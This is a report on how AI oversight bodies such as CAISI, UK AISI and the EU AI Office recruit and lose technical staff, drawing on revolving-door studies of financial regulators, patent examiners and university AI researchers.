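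Fall was a safer choice politically. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had worked at the Office of Naval Research. When he resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. But in April the department had presented Fall as the next director and praised his scientific leadership, and its statement to Mitchell didn't mention that he would be there only briefly.

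If the appointment really was temporary, his departure shows that the department was slow to find a permanent director, not that it failed to keep one. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST less than three weeks earlier, took over CAISI as well. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but the Associated Press later found that CAISI still had no permanent director.

None of these reports suggests that an AI company lured Fall away.

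### The order to stop publishing

Between the two departures, CAISI lost much of its public role. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The director of one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

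A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Some administration officials resented this because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. People familiar with the matter thought the halt had put the centre's future in doubt.

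Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration in a letter to let CAISI keep working with the NSA and publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that businesses had learned from them about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, in July, although the Commerce Department took part.

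It is not known whether any staff have left CAISI because of the halt, and the Wall Street Journal's article mentions no resignations over it. The halt could easily make recruitment harder, though. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and some may accept lower pay partly because they can tell the public what they find. If more of the testing becomes classified, the centre would also share some of the EU AI Office's problems, because it would need people with security clearances, which can take months to obtain and which foreign nationals generally can't hold.

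Although OpenAI competes with CAISI for testers, it sided with the centre in this dispute, calling on the government to give it more money and responsibilities while the White House was restricting it. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, also praised the centre's testing. The company had its own reasons for this support. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the order could disrupt companies' release plans if security officials judged a model too risky, and a civilian centre that already knows the companies may look like the easier examiner.

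The dispute has continued to affect who works at the centre. CNA reports that around April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it. As of October, the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

CAISI's small budget also limits its hiring. Its regular funding is $10 million a year, which would pay for only 18 people at the $550,000 that an Anthropic engineer reportedly earns, with almost nothing left for computers or an office. Permission to pay higher salaries would therefore not help much without a larger budget.

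### How far the causes can be separated

People put off by public-sector pay may never apply to a public body. They are then not counted among its departures or its failed recruitments, so it is easy to underestimate the effect of company pay.

Even with perfect records, nobody could assign each cause a fixed share of the shortfall, because the effect of each cause depends on the others. Suppose 60 suitable EU citizens would be willing to live in Brussels. Only a third would accept the pay, which leaves 20, and half of those take another job during the long wait, which leaves 10. Matching company pay would raise the number to 30, a gain of 20. Hiring without delay would raise it to 20, a gain of 10. Doing both would raise it to 60, a gain of 50, which is 20 more than the separate gains combined. Those 20 people can't be attributed to either cause alone, because they would come only if the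 office both paid more and hired faster.

Slow hiring and company recruitment can both contribute to the loss of the same candidate. If someone waits five months for the Commission and then accepts a job at Google DeepMind, an observer could reasonably blame either the Commission or the company. Records of when candidates applied, what they were offered and why they withdrew would help distinguish the two causes, as would asking people who resign the same questions.

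The effect of company recruitment is easier to separate from other causes where a government made the decision itself. The US government removed Burns, stopped CAISI from publishing and planned the White House transfers. These events explain CAISI's visible troubles in 2026 better than company pay does, although pay may well be keeping good applicants away too. At the EU AI Office, pay and hiring rules both contribute, and the available evidence doesn't show which matters more. UK AISI competes with the same companies, but it pays more than the EU office, has fewer nationality restrictions and has built a large technical team. So company pay alone doesn't make it impossible to staff an oversight body, at least while enough people are willing to earn less for a few years.

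| Cause | Body affected | Stops hiring or drives people out? | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pay | All three | Mainly stops hiring; may also shorten stays | Public salaries far below reported company packages | Strong that a gap exists; weak on how many people it deters |
| Slow recruitment | EU AI Office | Stops hiring | Uuk's account of candidates taking other jobs; adviser's post empty nine months after applications closed | Moderate |
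| Citizenship and national balance | EU AI Office | Stops hiring | Commission rules; Scott Morton's withdrawal; Baneth's account of unwritten pressure | Strong for the citizenship rule; weak for the effect of national balance |
| Few experts willing to live in Brussels | EU AI Office | Stops hiring | Opinions of Pal and Baneth | Weak to moderate |
| Jobs at another public body | EU AI Office | Drives people out or attracts them away | At least two moves to UK AISI in 2025 | Strong for the moves; none for the reasons |
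| Political removal | CAISI | Both | Several reports about Burns | Strong that the government removed him; moderate for the Anthropic explanation |
| Leadership turnover | CAISI | Could do both | Fall's resignation after three months | Strong for the resignation; weak for its cause and its effect on other staff |
| Halt to publication | CAISI | Could do both | Wall Street Journal report and Budd's letter | Strong for the halt; weak for any effect on staffing |
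| Job cuts in 2025 | NIST, including CAISI | Drives people out | Reported plan to dismiss probationary staff; Reich's statement that most institute staff remained | Weak for a large loss at CAISI |
| Small budget | CAISI | Stops hiring | Regular funding of $10 million a year | Strong for the limit; weak on how many hires it has prevented |

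## What do finance, patent offices and universities show about losing experts to industry?

AI oversight bodies are only a few years old, but financial regulators have competed with better-paying employers for decades. Economists have followed the careers of thousands of the regulators' staff, and other researchers have done the same for patent examiners and university scientists. These studies give some idea of what happens when industry hires experts away, although most of the organisations studied are much larger than an AI testing institute.

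### Why skilled regulators leave

In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) built a mathematical model to explain why financial regulators seem less skilled than the bankers they supervise. Workers in the model are either skilled or less skilled, and they can work for a bank, overseeing investment projects, or for a regulator, investigating bankers for misconduct. Skilled workers are more likely to succeed at either job.

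In Bond and Glode's model, competition between banks raises a banker's expected pay until it equals the profit her employer expects from her work. Regulators can pay less because their staff also get a nonfinancial benefit, such as a sense of public purpose. Bond and Glode assume that this benefit is the same for everyone and exceeds what a banker could expect to gain from fraud or other misconduct. The net benefit of working for a regulator is this nonfinancial benefit minus the expected gain from misconduct.

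In one numerical example, a skilled worker succeeds two times in three and a less skilled worker one time in three. A successful project earns a bank 300, so banks pay the two workers 200 and 100 on average. Workers value the net benefit of working for a regulator at 50, so a regulator can attract them for 150 and 50.

A skilled worker is therefore twice as productive as a less skilled one but costs the regulator three times as much. With a budget of 300, the regulator could hire two skilled workers, who would complete 1.33 successful investigations on average, or six less skilled workers, who would complete 2. It therefore hires less skilled workers first, and hires skilled ones only if it has money left after employing every less skilled worker in the market. A bigger budget pays for more investigations, but bankers remain more skilled as a group than the regulator's staff.

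Suppose a boom raises the profit on a successful project from 300 to 450, while the net benefit of working for a regulator stays at 50. A less skilled banker's pay rises by half, from 100 to 150, but the regulator's cost of hiring the same person doubles, from 50 to 100. The regulator's budget of 300 then pays for three people instead of six.

If the regulator employs both skilled and less skilled workers, the skilled ones leave first in a banking boom, because they were only just willing to work there before it, whereas the less skilled ones clearly preferred the regulator to banking. The remaining regulators have more bankers to watch, so they catch a smaller share of the misconduct and bankers commit more of it.

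Bond and Glode also extend the model to cover a whole career. Skilled young workers go straight into banking, while less skilled ones start at the regulator, where some of them become skilled. Suppose banks pay 300 for each success and the regulator pays 150. Ignoring any gains from misconduct, an employee who has become skilled at the regulator would earn 100 more at a bank, and one who has not would earn 50 more. If changing jobs costs the equivalent of 75, only the skilled employee leaves, so the regulator has in effect trained staff for the banks.

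Bond and Glode say the model should apply wherever overseers and the people they oversee need "broadly similar knowledge and training". That is true of AI testing, since UK AISI and the companies want many of the same people. But the model also assumes that enough less skilled workers can replace a skilled one, and Bond and Glode accept that their results depend on some such substitution. If none of the six less skilled investigators could design a test for an AI agent, they would complete no such tests. A testing institute in that position has to pay for scarce skill or leave the work undone.

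People also differ in how much they value public work, and the UK AISI staff who turned down far better-paid jobs must value it highly. When Bond and Glode allow for such differences, their result depends on how much the last person the regulator needs to recruit values public work. An institute that needs 100 testers can fill its posts with unusually committed people. If it needed 1,000, it would have to recruit some who cared less about the work and wanted more money.

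The model can also produce a vicious circle. Weak enforcement makes banking more attractive to people who might misbehave, which raises the pay regulators must offer and leaves them with fewer staff to enforce the rules. Two countries with similar budgets could therefore end up with very different amounts of misconduct. This is probably less of a problem in AI, because a safety researcher doesn't usually profit from weak oversight, except perhaps through her shares.

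### Did booms drain the banking regulators?

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied how staff at US banking regulators moved between jobs in good times and bad. They collected the CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for a federal or state banking regulator from a professional networking website, and traced their moves year by year from 1988 to 2013.

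As the model predicts, regulators lost more people to the private sector when the economy was doing well. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, changes in departures mattered much more than changes in recruitment. Around a recession, the share of the sample leaving a regulator for the private sector fell by about 1.35 percentage points, while the share moving the other way rose by about 0.15 points. Regulators also tended to gain fewer people, on balance, in states and years when local banks were more profitable, so demand from the banks seems to have mattered as well as the national economy.

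In the non-recession years of the 1990s, about 3.5% of people in the sample who were working or looking for work left a regulator for the private sector each year. Because that group includes people who were not at a regulator that year, regulators lost a larger share of their own staff than 3.5%.

The evidence on skill supports only part of the theory. People with a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree stayed about two years less than their colleagues, a large difference given the median stay of six years. But booms did not affect them significantly more than other staff, although the theory predicts that the most skilled regulators leave first. A degree is a crude measure of skill, though, since someone with an MBA may know less about examining a bank than a colleague with 15 years' experience.

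Recruits also stayed for less time. On the study's estimated trend, 88% of those who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined in 2008. Yet the Federal Reserve kept roughly 22,000 employees over the period, with a slight decline towards the end, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had roughly 8,000 for two decades. Both evidently could fill most vacancies, but Lucca and colleagues did not measure whether the newcomers examined banks as well as their predecessors had.

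If AI oversight bodies follow the same pattern, they will find it hardest to keep staff when AI companies are growing fastest, which is also when the companies release the most models to test. A slump in the industry would bring the oversight bodies more applicants. Losing staff during a boom would be riskier for a small institute than for the Federal Reserve, which has thousands of other employees to draw on while it trains replacements.

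Political upheaval can make these losses worse. Bond and Glode quote an August 2010 Financial Times report that resignations at the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, had doubled in one quarter. The government had just announced plans to break up the regulator, and private employers had started hiring again. A frontline supervisor who resigned that summer might have left for both reasons, as might someone leaving CAISI for an AI company in 2026.

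### Do future job prospects make officials strict or lenient?

An official who hopes to work in industry has reason to enforce the rules strictly if companies want her expertise, because difficult cases build her skills and demonstrate them to employers. She might also favour complicated rules, since companies would pay more for someone who understands them. If companies want favours or influence instead, she has reason to be lenient with a future employer.

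deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested these predictions at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31% had joined private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers judged how strict each lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

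SEC lawyers who later joined private firms obtained larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but their other results were similar. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. These results suggest that the lawyers were not, on average, going easy on companies to get jobs.

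By some measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. In both cases, personal connections may have been worth more to the employer. The published version of the study, *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, reports some evidence of leniency alongside its main result.

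The study covers only what happened after the SEC had filed civil charges. An investigation that a lawyer had persuaded her colleagues to drop would not appear in the data. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Several years later, in *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) still considered the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive.

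Another explanation for the strict lawyers is that the best ones won bigger cases and also received better job offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for each lawyer's law school and experience, and their results held up. They add that it may not matter for policy which explanation is right, because the SEC gets tough enforcement either way. But it matters a lot for capacity, because if law firms hire the best lawyers, the SEC can lose its most effective staff even if none of them ever did a future employer a favour.

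Patent examiners behaved differently. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Most of these were law firms that file applications for inventors. According to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, the study covered more than 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom left to join law firms.

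Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. For example, an examiner who would normally approve 60 out of 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 out of 100 from her future employer. The patent office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random within each specialism, so these examiners probably didn't pick out the easy ones.

Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at how examiners treated other firms that might have hired them, because examiners may join firms whose work they already admire. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed at the patent office were not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The favoured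 patents received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

None of this requires an explicit deal. An examiner might avoid annoying a firm simply because she would like to work there.

The patent and SEC results are compatible because deHaan and colleagues measured how strict SEC lawyers were overall, while Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how the same patent examiner treated different firms. An official could be strict with most companies and still favour the one she hopes to join. Scrutiny may also explain some of the difference, since SEC lawyers' results appear in court records, while senior patent examiners often approve their junior colleagues' decisions with little checking.

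Lucca and colleagues found that more staff left banking regulators for the private sector at times and in places with more enforcement. They would expect the opposite if officials were trading leniency for jobs. Hiring by the regulators rose considerably more than departures, perhaps because people joined to learn rules that had become important. Lucca and colleagues warn that these overall movements can't rule out favours by individual officials.

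An AI tester who wants to work on frontier models will, like a patent examiner, spend much of her time examining possible employers, because only a handful of companies develop those models. An SEC lawyer, by contrast, can choose from many law firms and need not offend most of them in any particular case.

But an AI tester can also impress a company by being strict, since companies want people who can find dangerous flaws. She may be more tempted to go easy when deciding what to publish, since serious public criticism could embarrass the company even if it valued the discovery. A study of AI testers would therefore need to compare what they told companies privately with what they told the public.

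UK AISI and CAISI also have no enforcement power, so their testers can do less for a future employer than a patent examiner can. The patent study is more relevant to the EU AI Office, which does have enforcement power. The office's early enforcement decisions will be easier to compare if it records who worked on each one.

### When companies want connections more than skill

Agency leaders have different careers from agency specialists. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of people who led 50 US agencies between 2000 and 2022. These leaders were on average 54 when they took charge, and 69% had already worked in the private sector. After stepping down, 64% moved to the private sector, so many of them were going back.

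Career moves between the public and private sectors were 86% more likely after the presidency changed party. The 64% figure is therefore more relevant to the Biden officials who joined AI companies than to a tester who resigns from UK AISI. The figure also includes moves to any private employer, not just to companies that the agency regulated.

Agencies run by people who had moved between the two sectors took 53% more enforcement actions a year, and the total value of those actions was almost six times as high. They were also 45% to 60% more likely to issue rules of above-average complexity, depending on how Duchin and Wang measured complexity. This fits the idea that regulators use strict enforcement and complicated rules to increase their own market value. But investigations can take years, so a new head may get the credit for a large fine that resulted from work done under her predecessor.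 The paper also gives its sample size as both roughly 500 people and 1,338, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact percentages.

Strict oversight may lead firms to hire the overseer's staff. Duchin and Wang cite research by Hendricks and colleagues which found that audit firms hired former employees of the US audit regulator in response to poor inspection reports. These firms presumably wanted help fixing their problems or dealing with the next inspection. An AI company could have the same reasons to recruit a tester who had just found serious flaws in its model, and the oversight body would then lose a proven tester.

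In Japan, companies seem to have hired senior officials mainly for their connections. In *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, Incerti (2025) used a decade of government records on the first job each civil servant took after leaving government. Senior officials from powerful economic ministries were more likely to join private companies. Those companies then received more government loans, and investors reacted well to the appointments.

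Many lower-ranking officials went to non-profits linked to ministries, and non-profits led by former officials received more valuable government contracts. Incerti argues that ministries help create these jobs to make modestly paid government careers more attractive to recruits. About half of the former officials went to public corporations or non-profits, so a study of private companies alone would not have shown this pattern.

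These officials were mostly generalists who retired at around 60. Interviewees often said that former officials lacked technical or managerial expertise. Their ministries would have lost them soon anyway, so any harm to the public came from favourable treatment rather than a shortage of skill. AI companies' recruitment of former politicians raises similar concerns. The Japanese results are very weak evidence about what happens when a 30-year-old leaves UK AISI in the middle of a testing project.

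CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) points out that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door can depend on which agency they study. This is probably also true within AI oversight, since a Commission official enforcing the AI Act would offer a company different things than a cyber specialist at UK AISI would.

### From conduct to capacity

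None of these studies of regulators measures what an agency could no longer do after particular experts left. Lucca and colleagues come closest by measuring how long people stayed, but a short stay causes little harm if a good replacement is ready. Lenient patent decisions are also a failure of oversight, but the examiners made them while they still worked at the patent office.

The organisations also differ greatly in size, pay and powers. The pay comparisons below for the two AI bodies set their highest advertised salaries against the informal estimate of $550,000 for an Anthropic engineer. The comparisons for patent examiners use typical pay after about two years in the job.

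| Body | Relevant staff | Private pay compared with public pay | Main power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | About 22,000 employees | Not reported in the study | Can order banks to correct problems |
| FDIC | About 8,000 employees | Not reported in the study | Can order corrections and end a bank's deposit insurance |
| SEC | 336 lawyers in the study | Substantially higher for talented lawyers | Can sue companies and executives |
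| US patent office | More than 8,400 examiners | Up to about twice as high | Can grant or refuse patents |
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | About 2.8 times as high | None |
| EU AI Office | Over 40 safety staff | About 4.6 times as high | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines |

Private employers pay enough more than the patent office to cause high turnover among its examiners, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. After two years, examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000. Those without a law degree can expect $100,000 or more as patent agents in most big cities, and those with one can start at up to $160,000 as patent attorneys. If gaps of that size lead examiners to leave, the much wider gaps in AI should make it at least as hard to keep people who are mainly interested in money.

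But patent examiners are easier to replace than senior AI testers, because the patent office recruits most of them straight from university and trains them for several months.

The patent office could still provide a good test of lost capacity because its examiners work in small, specialised teams. One team, for example, handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives. Such a team is much more like a group of biological-weapons testers than the whole Federal Reserve is. Researchers could compare teams that lost their most experienced examiner to a law firm with similar teams that did not, and see whether applications took longer or courts later overturned more of the patents.

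### AI researchers who left universities

Universities are a closer comparison for AI oversight because they have lost people with the same skills to some of the same companies. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used the employers listed on 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 to identify when researchers changed jobs. Only 294,000 of the nearly 1.2 million apparent authors had more than one paper, so most of the analysis covers people whose work could be followed over five years.

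One study of AI researchers found a growing net flow from universities to industry, especially from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers were more likely to move if their papers had attracted more citations or if they worked on deep learning, the most commercially useful field and the technique behind today's frontier models.

Jurowetzki and colleagues also tried to estimate what would have happened if the researchers had stayed in academia. About 10% of the academics moved to industry. They matched each of these with a similar academic who never left, by field, gender, number of papers and citations, and length of publishing record. They then assigned the one who stayed an imaginary moving date at the same point in their career, and compared how the pair's citations changed after that date.

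Researchers' influence rose at first after they moved to industry, then declined as they spent more time there. The paper interprets the decline as a sign that knowledge was becoming private. That is plausible, but people may also publish less because they have moved into management or product work. Career histories based on papers also miss anyone who joined a company and never published again, since that person would not appear to have moved.

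The same method would be hard to apply to UK AISI's testers, because such a small group would have few close matches. Even among the academics, the people who moved might have been more ambitious or had better offers, and their publications would not show either. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data and could not fully separate the attraction of higher pay from that of better computers and data.

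Citations are also an imperfect measure of what the public loses. According to Jurowetzki and colleagues, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a disagreement with senior managers over a paper on the risks and limitations of large language models. As her employer, Google had some control over what she could publish about its technology. A regulator could lose access to that kind of criticism even if the researcher's other papers were cited more often.

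Gofman and Jin (2019) studied university departments that lost AI professors to industry. According to a summary by Jurowetzki and colleagues, the departures reduced entrepreneurship in those departments. Their study comes closer to measuring lost capacity than the studies of regulators' conduct do, because it concerns what other people in the institution did afterwards.

Founding companies is very different from testing models, and a department that produces fewer start-ups may still teach and do research well. An equivalent study of UK AISI would compare how long junior testers take to run an evaluation alone when their team leader has left for a company and when their team leader has stayed.

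## Do experts who move the other way make up for the losses?

Some of the most senior people at UK AISI and its American counterpart used to work for companies whose models those institutes now test. How far they make up for departures depends largely on how long they stay and how much of their knowledge they are free to use.

### From companies to public bodies

Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2024. Its website listed him as chief scientist in June 2026, so he has stayed for at least two years.

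Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, helped set up UK AISI and became its chief technology officer. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up that post and her job as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair, a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, rather than joining an AI company. The government promised to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

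Simon Möller went from Google to the EU AI Office's safety unit, where he was working in September 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz joined the unit from UK AISI and is now its Lead of AI Safety, according to her CPDP conference biography, *Friederike Grosse-Holz*. In December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the unit finally had a permanent head, Delescluse, who had spent two decades in digital policy. Neither he nor Grosse-Holz appears to have come from an AI company.

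Paul Christiano has moved between companies, non-profits and government. He led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and started a model-testing project that is now part of the independent evaluator METR. He later became head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, where his duties included designing and running tests of frontier models (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He held that post from 2024 to 2026 and still advises the institute, but his main job is now running ARC (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

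In September 2026 Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining that board too. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

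Christiano will withdraw from all of CAISI's model evaluations and all its work on OpenAI to manage the conflict of interest. CAISI therefore still has him as an adviser but can't use him for the testing it originally hired him to do, a loss that a count of its staff would not show.

### Why some accept lower pay

Irving explained his own move in *Why I joined AISI*, a post for the institute's website. He worried that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself. Researchers had known about many of the problems for years without solving them, so he thought governments needed to understand the risks in time to coordinate a response. He also thought that most people at AI companies meant well, but that competition constantly pushed them to put speed before caution.

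He also expected to achieve more at the institute. He wrote that all safety work was short of people, but that technical work connected to policy had a greater shortage, especially of senior researchers. All but one of the many people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice.

Irving also had a more personal reason for moving. Safety research at a company can also speed up AI development by helping the company build more useful models. Irving thought the benefits often justified this but found it uncomfortable to live with every day. Higher pay would not remove that discomfort, so public bodies may find some researchers easier to recruit than the pay gap suggests.

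The post is also a recruitment advertisement, and someone who regretted the move would be unlikely to write one. Irving's argument about scarcity weakens as more people follow him, and he said himself that it would be bad if every safety researcher did policy-related work.

The UK AISI staff who described their work as a "tour of duty" could limit how much pay they gave up by staying only a short time. The institute's top salary is about $355,000 a year below the reported pay of a mid-level Anthropic engineer. That difference adds up to $710,000 before tax over two years and more than $3.5 million over ten. A well-paid engineer with savings could plan for the two-year loss.

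Many company employees at least sympathise with oversight. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. If 5% of them took jobs at public bodies, that would be 65 people, more than the EU AI Office seems to have in its safety unit. But signing a letter takes much less commitment than changing jobs, and most of the signatories presumably like the jobs they have.

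### What former company staff know, and for how long

Knowing how companies train their models helps officials write rules that work. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that officials need this knowledge to set computing thresholds or decide what auditors should be able to check. A threshold based only on the computing power used in training, for example, can miss a developer that improves its model by letting it work longer on each question.

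Former employees also know what records to ask for. An outsider might ask a developer whether it had tested a model's hacking skills, and receive a short summary. Someone who had run such tests could ask for the full logs, including failed attempts, and find out which version the company had tested and whether its safeguards were on. This knowledge is particularly valuable at the EU AI Office, which can compel companies to answer, whereas UK AISI has to rely on their cooperation.

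Accounts differ on how much UK AISI already learns from companies. The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models, while the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be right if companies discuss their general methods but keep the details of their best models secret. Former company employees can help the institute judge what it hears, although their confidentiality agreements probably stop them from passing on trade secrets.

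Security rules can also keep this knowledge from the officials who need it. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that clearance procedures can prevent experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. For example, an American engineer who understands exactly how a model carried out an attack might be excluded from a classified meeting about it.

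Inside knowledge cannot make up for losing access to a model. CBS News reports that Anthropic did not share Claude Mythos 5.1 with testing bodies outside the US, including UK AISI. A former Anthropic employee at the institute might guess what the model could do, but could not test it.

There seems to be no study of how quickly inside knowledge goes out of date. ACOBA thought that 14 months and a change of government had made Rishi Sunak's information less useful to Anthropic, and details of a company's training runs could easily go out of date faster. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, so his direct experience of its internal procedures was about three years old when he joined the US institute.

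Paul Christiano's knowledge of training methods lasted better. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model partly on people's judgments of its answers, and companies were still using the method. But he told reporters in October 2026 that it would probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He also predicted that much of AI development would soon be extremely hard for people to follow. If he is right, even recent company experience will become less useful.

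Because recruits' knowledge of the companies goes out of date, their years of experience are a poor measure of an institute's performance. Petropoulos and Reddel report in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the British and American institutes both used recruits' experience at frontier companies as a measure of progress. UK AISI hired people with a combined total of more than 50 years of this experience in under three months. That could mean ten people with five years each, or 25 people with two. The total also stays the same as the recruits' knowledge ages, so an institute could meet its target with people who last worked at a frontier company in 2021.

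### From companies and UK AISI to non-profits

Experts who leave an AI company can also strengthen oversight by joining or founding an independent organisation. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI. Even one such departure can contribute a lot, as when the testing project Christiano started at ARC became part of a leading evaluator.

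Not every departure from a company adds to oversight capacity. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. A testing institute or evaluator would gain rare knowledge by hiring him, but CBS News does not mention a new job. His warning may have influenced public opinion, but it did not add staff to any oversight body.

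If Coxon had gone to UK AISI instead, he might have had to keep quiet. Mint reports that the institute's workers sign strict non-disclosure agreements and express similar concerns in private. An expert who mainly wants to warn the public may therefore be more useful at a non-profit, while one who wants to test unreleased models may need to work for a government.

People also leave UK AISI for non-profits. Wallich now works at the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety organisation, where he mentors researchers and manages the relaunch of a fellowship meant to make specialists easier to hire. UK AISI lost an adviser, but it could later benefit from the people he trains. Some of his knowledge also stayed behind, because he and a colleague at UK AISI had developed training that has reached more than 400 civil servants. This one case doesn't show what share of the people leaving UK AISI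 go to non-profits.

### The argument for circulation

Supporters of movement between companies and government can argue that it attracts people who would otherwise never apply for public work. A 26-year-old engineer may be willing to spend three years at a testing institute only if she can still join a company afterwards. The finding that SEC lawyers who later joined private firms obtained larger damages suggests that hoping for a private-sector job need not make officials lenient.

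Whether this makes an institution larger depends on how many people it recruits and how long they stay. Once its size has settled, its staff equals the number of recruits a year multiplied by the average stay in years. For example, an institute that hires 20 people a year for an average of five years has a staff of 100. If an easy route to company jobs raised recruitment to 30 a year but cut the average stay to three years, the staff would fall to 90 despite the increase in hiring. If recruitment rose to 40 with the same three-year stay, the staff would grow to 120.

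Newcomers also need time to learn. If each recruit works at half the normal output for six months, the institute loses a quarter of a person-year per recruit. The three cases above then yield 95, 82.5 and 110 person-years of work, so this makes the second case worse and removes a quarter of the gain in the third. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which case is closest to UK AISI.

Circulation may still be worthwhile in a smaller institute because it brings in fresh knowledge. If an insider's detailed knowledge of company practice lost half its value every year, only an eighth would be left after three years, and 20 former employees would then have as much between them as two or three new arrivals. An institute that kept all its staff for a decade would have experienced testers but little first-hand knowledge of how companies were building their latest models.

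Former officials could also improve safety inside companies. Someone who has assessed risk reports at the EU AI Office would notice that a developer's draft left out an important test, and could get it fixed before the regulator had to ask, which would save the office time. But she could also use her inside knowledge to show the company the least it could do to satisfy the regulator. Whether her move helps oversight depends on the job the company gives her and whether it follows her advice.

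### Removing a conflict, or working around it

Recruits from industry can remove a financial conflict of interest by selling their shares, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic. He told The New York Times that the decision wasn't trivial because he had a mortgage, but that he thought it was right. As chair of UK AISI, he can now take part in decisions about Anthropic without gaining or losing money on those shares.

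If he had kept the shares, he would have had reason to stay out of decisions about Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic itself, because a damaging test result for OpenAI could help Anthropic. The same concern may be why Christiano is withdrawing from all model evaluations rather than only those of OpenAI's models. The institute would have kept its chair but lost his help with most of its important work.

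Recusal also doesn't stop people from using or sharing what they already know. Matt Clifford's original plan to keep chairing ARIA, the British research funding agency, while working for Anthropic raised this problem. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

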